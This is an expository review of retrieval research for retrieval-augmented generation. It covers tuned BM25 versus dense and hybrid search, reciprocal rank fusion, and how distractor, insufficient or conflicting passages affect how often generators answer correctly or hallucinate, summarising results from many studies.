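Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, asked whether poor settings had caused BM25 to lose on BrowseComp-Plus. They built a new agent, Pi-Serini, and changed several things at once. The table compares Pi-Serini with the two original agents, all using GPT-5. The original agents' accuracy figures are slightly higher than those above because Hsu and colleagues used a different model to judge the answers.

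| | Original agent, dense retrieval | Original agent, BM25 | Pi-Serini, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 parameters | – | defaults (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4) | k₁ = 25, b = 1 |
| Results per search | 5 | 5 | 1,000, with 5 shown at first |
| Text available | first 512 tokens | first 512 tokens | excerpts, then whole pages |
| Evidence pages anywhere in the results | 79.0% | 61.7% | 90.5% |
| Evidence pages shown to the agent | 79.0% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
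| Correct answers | 73.0% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

Pi-Serini with BM25 slightly outperformed the original agent with dense retrieval. With the newer GPT-5.5, it answered 83.1% correctly.

The new value of k₁ is far outside the range of 1.2 to 2 that Robertson and Zaragoza recommend. In a page of average length, ten occurrences of a word now add 7.4 times as much to the score as one occurrence, compared with 1.7 times under the defaults. This makes sense for long pages, which may mention a word once in passing but are more likely to be about it if they repeat it many times. Setting b to 1 stops very long pages from ranking higher just because they have room for more repetitions.

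In a test with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, changing only these two parameters raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues chose the values by trying many combinations on 100 of the benchmark's own questions, so the gain could be smaller on new questions. The gain is still large enough to suggest that default BM25 was a poor baseline for this collection.

Returning more results per search seems to have helped much less. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of results from 5 to 1,000, the share of evidence pages that appeared in the results rose from 70.5% to 95.8%. But the agent seldom looked far down the list, and the share it saw never exceeded 74.7%.

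GPT-5 was 16 points more accurate in Pi-Serini than with BM25 in the original agent, although it received about the same share of the evidence in both. Part of that gain may come from being able to read whole pages. When the BrowseComp-Plus researchers gave GPT-4.1 a tool for this, its accuracy with dense retrieval rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Hsu and colleagues did not run a dense retriever in the new agent. Their results show that the earlier comparison underrated BM25, but not that tuned BM25 is as good as dense retrieval under equal conditions. Dense retrieval might also gain from the better tools.

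### Merging the two rankings

Hybrid retrieval runs a keyword search and a dense search and merges the results. The scores can't simply be added, because they are on different scales. In the Lind example, the best BM25 score is 2.45 and the best similarity is 0.74. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

$$\text{RRF}(p) = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K + r_i(p)}$$

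Here rᵢ(p) is the position of passage p in list i, and K is a constant, often 60. A passage that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. For the original Lind query, the result is:

| Passage | BM25 position | Dense position | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (married Reyes) | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320 |
| P1 (members' page) | 1 | 5 | 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318 |
| P6 (born in Tromsø) | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
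| P3 (Reyes and Lind wed) | 5 | 2 | 1/65 + 1/62 = 0.0315 |
| P5 (Lynd, born in Oslo) | 2 | 6 | 1/62 + 1/66 = 0.0313 |
| P4 (Harbour Institute) | – | 4 | 1/64 = 0.0156 |

The generator gets P2, P1 and P6, which supply the marriage and the birthplace. Dense retrieval supplied the same two facts, and BM25 supplied only one. P4 drops to last place because only one search found it. RRF favors passages that appear in both lists, so it can give a low rank to a passage that only the better retriever could find.

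A high K gives the positions almost equal weight, so a passage needs to be in both lists to rank well. With K at zero, first place counts twice as much as second, and the top three become P2, P1 and P3, so the generator would receive information only about the marriage.

### Hybrid retrieval and hallucination

Mala, Gezici and Giannotti (2025), in *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested a hybrid on HaluBench, which combines questions from six datasets, including medical and financial ones. They multiplied each retriever's term in the RRF formula by a weight, giving BM25 more weight for specific queries and dense retrieval more for general ones. They also added synonyms to the query. Llama 3 8B answered 300 questions from the top three passages, and one person judged the answers. Averaged over the six datasets, the results were:

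| Retrieval | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Dense | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Hybrid | 80% | 9% | 10% |

BM25 led to fewer correct answers than dense retrieval but also to fewer hallucinations, because the generator declined to answer more often. The hybrid produced the most correct answers and the fewest hallucinations. On the COVID-19 questions, 58% of answers contained hallucinations with dense retrieval, compared with 20% with BM25 and 22% with the hybrid.

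These gains are surprisingly large, and a later study by the same researchers casts doubt on them. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti tested BM25 and the same dense model on a cleaned version of HaluBench. Dense retrieval's nDCG@3 hardly changed from the first study (0.783 to 0.778), but BM25's rose from 0.732 to 0.832, putting it ahead. They also dropped the synonyms, which had helped little and added some irrelevant words. The weighted form of RRF did worst of the merging methods they tried on HotpotQA.

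On that dataset, plain RRF also did worse than the learned sparse retriever SPLADE did alone. SPLADE had an nDCG@10 of 0.376 and the dense retriever 0.286, and merging them with RRF gave 0.359 because the weaker retriever got equal weight. Mala and colleagues got better results by rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and adding them with a weight of 0.7 for SPLADE and 0.3 for the dense retriever. This matched SPLADE alone at 0.376, and a reranker raised it to 0.386.

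They then gave the passages to three small generators, using 1,200 questions from each dataset. The table shows how the results changed when the hybrid with its reranker replaced Contriever, a dense retriever. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Generator | Dataset | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | HotpotQA | 37.8 → 49.3 | 9.3 → 16.0 | 52.9 → 34.8 |
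| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 37.9 → 46.3 | 13.4 → 16.7 | 48.7 → 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HotpotQA | 0.3 → 9.1 | 0.4 → 30.8 | 99.3 → 60.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | HaluBench | 42.1 → 46.1 | 27.2 → 35.7 | 30.7 → 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluBench | 35.9 → 39.5 | 26.9 → 31.2 | 37.2 → 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluBench | 7.8 → 5.2 | 6.6 → 7.7 | 85.7 → 87.1 |

The first study found fewer hallucinations with hybrid retrieval, but this one found more in every row of its results table. In most cases, the generators declined to answer less often with the hybrid and gave both more correct answers and more false ones. When Qwen3 answered a HotpotQA question, it was right 80% of the time with Contriever and 75% with the hybrid. Whether the hybrid is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

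Mala and colleagues did not give the generators passages from SPLADE or BM25 alone, so the extra correct answers may come from SPLADE or the reranker rather than from merging. The results may also differ with larger generators.

### Keyword and hybrid search in the same agent

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues compared two kinds of search with the same agent. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) came close in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, but their second kind of search was hybrid rather than purely dense.

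In the keyword version, the agent wrote queries with AND, OR and NOT, and BM25 ranked the passages that met the conditions. For example, to find Lind's husband, the agent could require "Lind", accept any of "married", "wed" or "spouse", and exclude "Lynd". In the hybrid version, it wrote ordinary queries, and RRF merged the results of BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The questions came from three datasets and required facts from several passages.

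With Qwen3.5-Plus as the agent and a large copy of Wikipedia, keyword search led to 71.7% correct answers and hybrid search to 71.6%. On much smaller collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, hybrid search led 80.7% to 78.4%, mostly because of one dataset, MuSiQue. On the large collection, a weaker agent with 4 billion parameters scored about three points lower with keyword search than with hybrid search. A weak model has more trouble choosing the right search words, so it gains more from a search that can find relevant passages without them.

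Zeng and colleagues also removed the evidence for 400 questions from each dataset, so the agent should have declined to answer them. The keyword version gave a wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the hybrid version 12.8%. They suggest this is because a keyword search with strict conditions may return nothing, a clear sign that the evidence is missing. A dense search always returns the nearest passages, however distant, and the agent may treat them as evidence.

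Building the keyword index for the large collection took 1.3 hours, compared with 52 hours for the hybrid index. A stronger embedding model might change the result, since the 8-billion-parameter version found far more evidence on BrowseComp-Plus than the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

### Conditions that favour each method

| Condition | Favours keyword retrieval | Favours dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
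| Question wording | The question uses the documents' own terms | The question describes something in other words |
| Names and codes | A rare name, code or version number appears in both | The searcher does not know the name |
| Look-alike documents | An exact term separates the right one | The documents share the query's words but differ in meaning |
| Embedding model | Small, or trained on unrelated text | Large, or trained on similar questions and documents |
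| Rephrasing | A capable agent can try other words | The system gets one query, or the agent is weak |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of question wording. This effect is consistent with BM25's smaller lead on Sun and colleagues' roundabout questions, and it best explains why one embedding model lost on company documents and won on web pages. The row on look-alike documents is based mainly on how the two methods work, since the direct tests had only 20 and 30 questions.

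Collection size has no consistent effect on the gap between keyword and semantic search. As the collections grew, BM25's lead over dense retrieval on company documents barely changed, while dense retrieval's lead on web pages shrank. In both cases, the method that was ahead in the small collection stayed ahead in the large one.

Retrieving more results helps only if the query has some of the right words and a later step picks out the good results. With default settings and the original BrowseComp-Plus questions as queries, BM25 missed 86% of the evidence even in its first 1,000 results. In Pi-Serini, better queries and settings brought nearly all of the evidence into the results, but the agent did not see about a third of it.

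## What missing and misleading passages do to the text

A search can miss the evidence, find only part of it, or return it alongside passages that point to a wrong answer. The generator then declines to answer, answers from what it learned in training, or writes from the passages it was given, depending partly on what is wrong with them.

### Four kinds of bad input

| Input | Example for the Lind query | What the generator may write |
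|---|---|---|
| No relevant passage | Three passages about Norwegian fisheries | A refusal, or a guess from memory |
| Partial evidence | P2 and P6, without P4 | Her marriage and birthplace, with the employer omitted or invented |
| An unrelated passage beside the evidence | P2, P4, P6 and a paragraph about tides | Usually the same text as without the paragraph |
| A distractor | P5 | "Mara Lind was born in Oslo." |

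If the search finds nothing about Lind, the generator should decline to answer, because she is invented, so no model has learned anything about her. For a famous chemist, an answer from memory would often be accurate, though not faithful to the retrieved passages.

P5 can mislead the generator because it gives the right kind of answer, a city, but for someone with a slightly different name. P1 matches the query's words far better but contains no city to copy. The generator may choose Oslo even if it also receives P6.

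Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, compared the damage from missing evidence with the damage from distractors. They took sets of passages that contained the answer to a question, changed one document in each, and measured how often Llama 3 8B still answered correctly. These are the results for 327 questions from Natural Questions:

| Passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original set | 32.4% |
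| No passage with the answer | 0.0% |
| One passage gives a different answer | 24.5% |
| One passage makes a similar statement about another subject | 30.0% |
| One passage names the right answer but denies it | 54.7% |

Missing evidence did far more harm than a distractor. The odd-looking result in the last row seems to arise because a passage that denies the right answer also names it, and the model used the name despite the denial. The distractors were artificial, and the model dates from 2024.

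### Whether the passages are sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it supports a definite and plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless they also contain a way to settle the contradiction.

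A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient, while one naming the laboratory as CERN is sufficient. The story is nevertheless a popular myth.

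Passages can count as sufficient even when they are false. The definition of sufficiency allows this so that a system can check for it while running, without being given the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Searching the passages for the known answer matched them on 81%.

Joren and colleagues then tested five generators on these cases. People had judged the passages sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52, so a single answer changes either group's percentages by about two points.

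| Generator | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
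| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the passages were insufficient, every generator declined to answer at least half the time but still gave many wrong answers. The models are all from 2024, and current ones may decline more reliably.

Retrieved passages seem to make a generator less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure seems to cover only the questions whose passages were insufficient. Those questions may have been harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

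Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would also remove correct answers. On larger datasets, the best models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. In other cases, the model combined information from the passages with what it had learned in training. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a sitcom. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model filled in the role from its training.

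Joren and colleagues predicted which answers would be wrong by combining the generator's confidence estimate with a label for whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. An operator can then choose how high the predicted risk of error must be before the system withholds an answer. At some settings on HotpotQA, the answers Gemma still gave were over 10% more accurate than with confidence alone, but on MuSiQue adding the label did not improve Gemma's accuracy.

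Training a generator to decline questions was less successful. A small Mistral model was trained on 2,000 examples, with the answer changed to "I don't know" for 400 questions whose passages were insufficient. On MuSiQue, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Another option is to search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. For example, if a search for the specifications of a project's server finds only the server's ID, the system can look up that ID in another database.

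### Measuring how strongly a passage misleads

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score each distractor by how likely it is to draw an answer from the generator. They give the generator a question q and one passage p that lacks the answer, and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not answer the question. The score is:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

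Suppose the question is "Where was Mara Lind born?" and the generator gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.10 with P5 and 0.95 with P1. The distracting effect is then 0.90 for P5 and only 0.05 for P1. P1, which BM25 ranked first, would do little harm beyond taking up a place among the retrieved passages.

Amiraz and colleagues scored how distracting the wrong passages returned by a dense retriever, E5, were, with and without a cross-encoder reranking the results. They did not test BM25. Wrong passages near the top of the list were the most distracting on average, and those in the top five were even more distracting after reranking. A wrong passage has to resemble an answer for both the retriever and the reranker to rank it highly, and the same resemblance misleads the generator.

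They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors. The most effective kind gave a wrong answer in uncertain terms, for example by saying that something "may have" happened. Reranked dense retrieval supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but other methods supplied it for about 48% of the questions.

Scores were strongly correlated across generators, so mostly the same passages mislead all of them, but the size of the effect can vary widely. One invented passage described it as a misconception that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 0.97 with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and 0.04 with one of 70 billion. Falcon 3 3B gave that film as its answer even though its input also included the gold passage, which named the right film.

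To measure the damage more generally, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold passage with either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). The table gives the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, and how many percentage points each generator lost when a distractor was next to it:

| Generator | Gold passage only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
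|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

A single hard distractor lowered every generator's score by at least 5.9 points, even though the evidence was present. The three smallest models' scores fell the most. The researchers chose these distractors because they were especially misleading, so an average wrong passage would lower scores less.

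Retriever developers already train on hard negatives, and Amiraz and colleagues tried the same idea on the generator. They trained models on 800 questions with five passages each, taken from the dense retriever, from the reranker, or from the most distracting passages that any method had produced. In the last set, half the questions had no relevant passage. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions were:

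| Training passages | Correct, relevant passage present | Correct, no relevant passage | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Dense retriever | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Training on hard examples helped only on questions with no relevant passage. The model can answer those correctly only from memory, so it mainly learned to ignore bad passages and use memorized facts. When a relevant passage was present, it did slightly worse than the models trained on ordinary passages. This training would suit a general question-answering system better than a company's support assistant, which should answer only from the current documents.

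### Why a stronger retriever can return worse distractors

The wrong passages that a weak retriever returns often share only a few words with the query. A stronger retriever filters those out, and the wrong passages it still returns tend to have the right subject and the right kind of answer, as P5 does.

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave three generators one gold passage and a growing number of wrong ones, which came from E5, Contriever, BM25 or a random draw. E5 was the best of the three retrievers on these questions, and its wrong passages did the most harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones. Some of E5's "wrong" passages may have contained valid answers that the reference list lacked, which would exaggerate how much more harm they did.

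*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) found that a distractor lowered accuracy even when it came from a retriever trained on hard negatives. Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding one distractor from Contriever lowered this to 42.8%, and adding one from ADORE, which was trained on hard negatives, lowered it to 40.7%.

The gold passage was always present in these experiments, so they don't show that the weaker retriever is the better choice. In ordinary use, E5 had a Recall@40 of 0.90 on Jin and colleagues' questions, compared with 0.73 for BM25.

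Newer generators seem to lose less. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The additions were either on a similar subject or chosen at random. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Generator | Source alone | 2 similar | 2 random | 4 similar | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
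| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by three to four points more than random ones did. For Gemini and Grok, the difference was small and inconsistent in direction. The similar documents were also slightly longer, which may account for part of the loss.

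Luo and colleagues chose distractors that shared a subject with the source but lacked the answer. They did not look for documents with a tempting wrong answer, so their distractors were probably less distracting than Amiraz and colleagues' hard ones. Their results suggest that related documents without the answer still do some harm to current generators. Because they did not compare retrievers, it remains unclear whether a stronger retriever's mistakes are still the most harmful.

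*Sieve and Sage* is also recent, but its main tests use Llama 3 8B, so it adds little evidence about current generators. It is more useful on rankers. Won and colleagues mixed their artificial distractors with retrieved passages for medical questions and had a reranker order the 24 passages. The gold passage had an average rank of 3.7, behind the passage with a different answer (2.2) and the one denying the right answer (1.8). The reranker scored passages by how well they matched the question, and a passage with a false answer can match as well as one with the right answer.

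They propose a small classifier that checks the retrieved passages for distractors before the generator receives anything. On 491 medical questions, their system gave 140 wrong answers, while an earlier system trained to decline gave 319. But their scoring counts a refusal as correct whenever the set contains a distractor, even if it also contains the evidence. Under that rule, a system given P5 and P6 should decline, although P6 states Lind's birthplace.

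### The claim that random passages help

Cuconasu and colleagues also reported that adding random passages could make answers more accurate. When the gold passage was next to the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, although adding only one lowered it to 48.6%. Adding random passages to retrieved ones raised accuracy by up to 7 points, a relative gain of about 35%. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also raised accuracy.

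In one example, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the gold passage said that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" when given only this passage, but answered correctly when two random passages were added. One suggested explanation is that a model's attention may concentrate on too few words when the input is short, and that extra text spreads it out.

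Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gain but traced most of it to the experiment's rules for answers. The prompt set a limit of five tokens and offered "NO-RES" as a way to decline, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. These rules caused more failures when the input was short. Given only the gold passage, Llama 3 often produced a row of underscores instead of an answer.

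They then used the models' normal chat format, dropped the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed 100 tokens. The table gives accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages added:

| Generator | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
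| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Under the revised prompt, random passages made every model slightly less accurate. With a third prompt, Qwen2.5 still gained 2 points from them, but the other models did not. Mazuryk and colleagues changed the prompt only in tests that included the gold passage, so they did not recheck the larger gain from adding random passages to retrieved ones. That gain was measured with the original prompt and output limit, so it may have had the same cause.

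### How many passages to supply

A larger k makes it more likely that the evidence is in the input but also adds distractors. A simple model of the trade-off is:

$$\text{accuracy}(k) \approx R(k)\,(1 - m)^{k-1}$$

R(k) is the chance that the top k include the one passage with the evidence, and m is the chance that any other passage leads the generator to a wrong answer. With invented values for both, the results are:

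| k | R(k) | Accuracy if m = 0.5% | Accuracy if m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.85 | **0.77** | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.74 | **0.87** |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

In the model, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of passages, k, grows, and a generator that is harder to mislead can use more passages before accuracy falls. Jin and colleagues found a similar curve with real data when they used the E5 retriever. The accuracy of all four generators they tested rose, then fell or levelled off as k grew. With the BM25 retriever, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly, as the model would predict for less harmful distractors.

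*LongRAG* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which retrieving 200 short passages gave a recall of 91% but the answers got markedly worse. When the system retrieved much longer units of text instead, accuracy rose or held steady as it added more, up to eight.

The model oversimplifies by treating every distractor as equally harmful. The highest-ranked wrong passages tend to be the most distracting, so the first few may cause much of the drop in accuracy. When Cuconasu and colleagues placed the gold passage next to the question, the first distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 14 points, and the next 17 together lowered it by only 5 more.

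Current generators can often use far more passages than generators from 2024 could. In the news-article experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, all three commercial models did much better with 200 passages than with ten. Each question required several facts, so the higher recall helped more than it usually would.

The order of the passages also matters, at least for older models. With 18 distractors, Llama 2 answered correctly 37.8% of the time when the gold passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it was farthest away, and 18.0% when it was in the middle. Jin and colleagues therefore put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list and the lowest-ranked in the middle. This made little difference for short lists but consistently raised accuracy for long ones.

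### False answers from legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools answered from retrieved legal documents, yet each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it.

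Some errors involved cases from the wrong jurisdiction or cases that a later court had overruled. An overruled case can discuss exactly the right point of law, so the system may not be able to tell it from a valid one by its wording or meaning. To exclude it, the system needs a record of how later courts treated the case.

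## Whether better retrieval produces more accurate text

Better passages can improve a text only if the generator uses them. In some experiments, generators clearly responded to their passages, since passages guaranteed to contain the evidence made answers more accurate and distractors made them less accurate. In other experiments, changing the passages had almost no effect.

### Long answers written from random passages

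The best-known negative result comes from *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021). The researchers built a system that led the public ranking for ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A dense retriever supplied seven Wikipedia passages, and a generator with 486 million parameters wrote an answer of one or more paragraphs. The researchers then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones and changed nothing else.

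Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones lowered the answers' ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording with human answers, only from 24.42 to 24.20. When people compared the answers in pairs, they preferred the one written from retrieved passages in 40% of ratings and the one written from random passages in 33%, with the rest ties. When the generator was set to vary its wording more, they preferred the answer from random passages more often, by 37% to 31%.

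ROUGE-L alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, while the first RAG system scored 16.1. The longest human answers scored only 21.2, although people preferred them to the system's answers 68% to 14%. The human comparison is better evidence, but most of the judges were computer science students who often did not know the subject, so they may have missed differences in accuracy.

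The pattern was the same for questions where the retriever ranked the right document first, so poor retrieval does not explain it. Krishna and colleagues suggest two other causes. In a sample of 300 test questions, 81% had a paraphrase in the training set, so the generator could often reuse what it had learned there. The human answers it was trained to imitate also shared little wording with the retrieved passages, so training did little to teach it to use them.

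This generator was tiny by current standards, and its developers never instructed it to rely on the passages, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The control experiment is still useful because it directly tests whether a system uses its passages. Evaluators still need such checks, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, calls for better indicators of whether a model has successfully used its passages.

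### Answering from passages, from memory or from both

*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of answering the same questions. In strict mode, the generator must use only the retrieved passages and decline if they do not clearly support an answer. In soft mode, it can also use its general knowledge. In the third mode, it receives no passages.

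They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA into smaller questions, which they call facets, and retrieved five passages for each facet. Then they labelled each facet according to which modes succeeded and whether the passages supported the answer. These are the percentages for the medical facets:

| Label | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: retrieval found nothing relevant | 20.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
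| Misaligned: passages on the subject did not support the answer | 22.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overridden: relevant passages, but only soft mode or memory succeeded | 12.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| Helpful: passages corrected an error | 9.6 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Robust: all three modes succeeded | 35.1 | 13.7 | 8.3 |

On average, the generators overrode the evidence for 28.4% of the medical facets, while retrieval failed for 7.0%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 42.3% and 5.8%. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come less from poor retrieval than from generators not using good evidence.

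The labels don't support this conclusion well, because when strict mode fails, the passages may not contain the answer. In the paper's own example, the question is which Oklahoma football player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. The retriever gave one passage a high similarity of 0.82, but in strict mode the generator declined to answer. In soft mode it named the right player, Billy Vessels, although no passage supported that answer. The paper counts this as overridden evidence, but it looks like a retrieval failure in which the passages were relevant but insufficient.

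All three generators received passages from the same retriever for the same facets, yet 20.6% of the facets were labeled retrieval failures with Gemini and 0.1% with Llama. The label therefore depends heavily on how the generator behaves, so comparing the rate of retrieval failures with the rate of overridden evidence does not show whether the retriever or the generator was at fault.

The accuracy of the final answers is more informative. These are the F1 scores on the hard HotpotQA questions:

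| Generator | Strict | Soft | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |

All three models did best when they could combine passages with memory, and all did worse in strict mode than with no passages. So a rule that makes text more faithful to the passages can make it less accurate overall. But F1 gives no credit for declining to answer, which lowers the strict-mode scores even though some users would prefer a model that declines when unsure.

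Passages can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without them. When asked for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without passages but wrongly answered "Bosnian" in soft mode. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" until it received a document that omitted the player's name.

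### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Studies report different results when a passage contradicts something a model learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time.

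*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes this difference to the passages. If only the name in a passage is changed, the other details still fit the original person, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch has no such mismatch. The models were also from different years, which may explain part of the gap.

In his own experiment, he tested newer models on 450 questions from PopQA and put one false sentence before each question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

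Two changes to the experiment made the models resist more:

- If the model had already given its own answer before the false sentence arrived, Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models he tested resisted more when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 84.6% of the least-known subjects but only 53.8% of the best-known ones.
- If the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge, the rate of following fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. If the prompt told it to use only the document, the rate was close to 100%.

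An ordinary RAG prompt resembles the version of the experiment in which models followed the false sentence most often, because the generator receives passages and a question without first committing to an answer. In that version, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time, even for the best-known third of subjects. The generator's own knowledge therefore gives little protection against a false passage when it is the only one supplied. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, since a model could reasonably treat a bare sentence before a question as something the user wants it to assume.

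A model's memory matters more when the passages disagree. *MillStone* (2025) summarises tests with ConflictBank, a dataset of 533,000 claims with supporting evidence, in which models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that matched what they had learned. If one passage gives Canberra as Australia's capital and another gives Sydney, a model will probably choose Canberra. It has no memory of an obscure chemist like Lind to help it choose between Tromsø and Oslo.

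Researchers have also tried to control this balance inside the network. Some attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input, seem to draw mainly on the passages, and others on the model's memory. But *Memory vs. Context* (2026) reports experiments in which heads switched roles when the conflict between passage and memory changed slightly, so adjusting one head is not a reliable way to make a model follow its passages.

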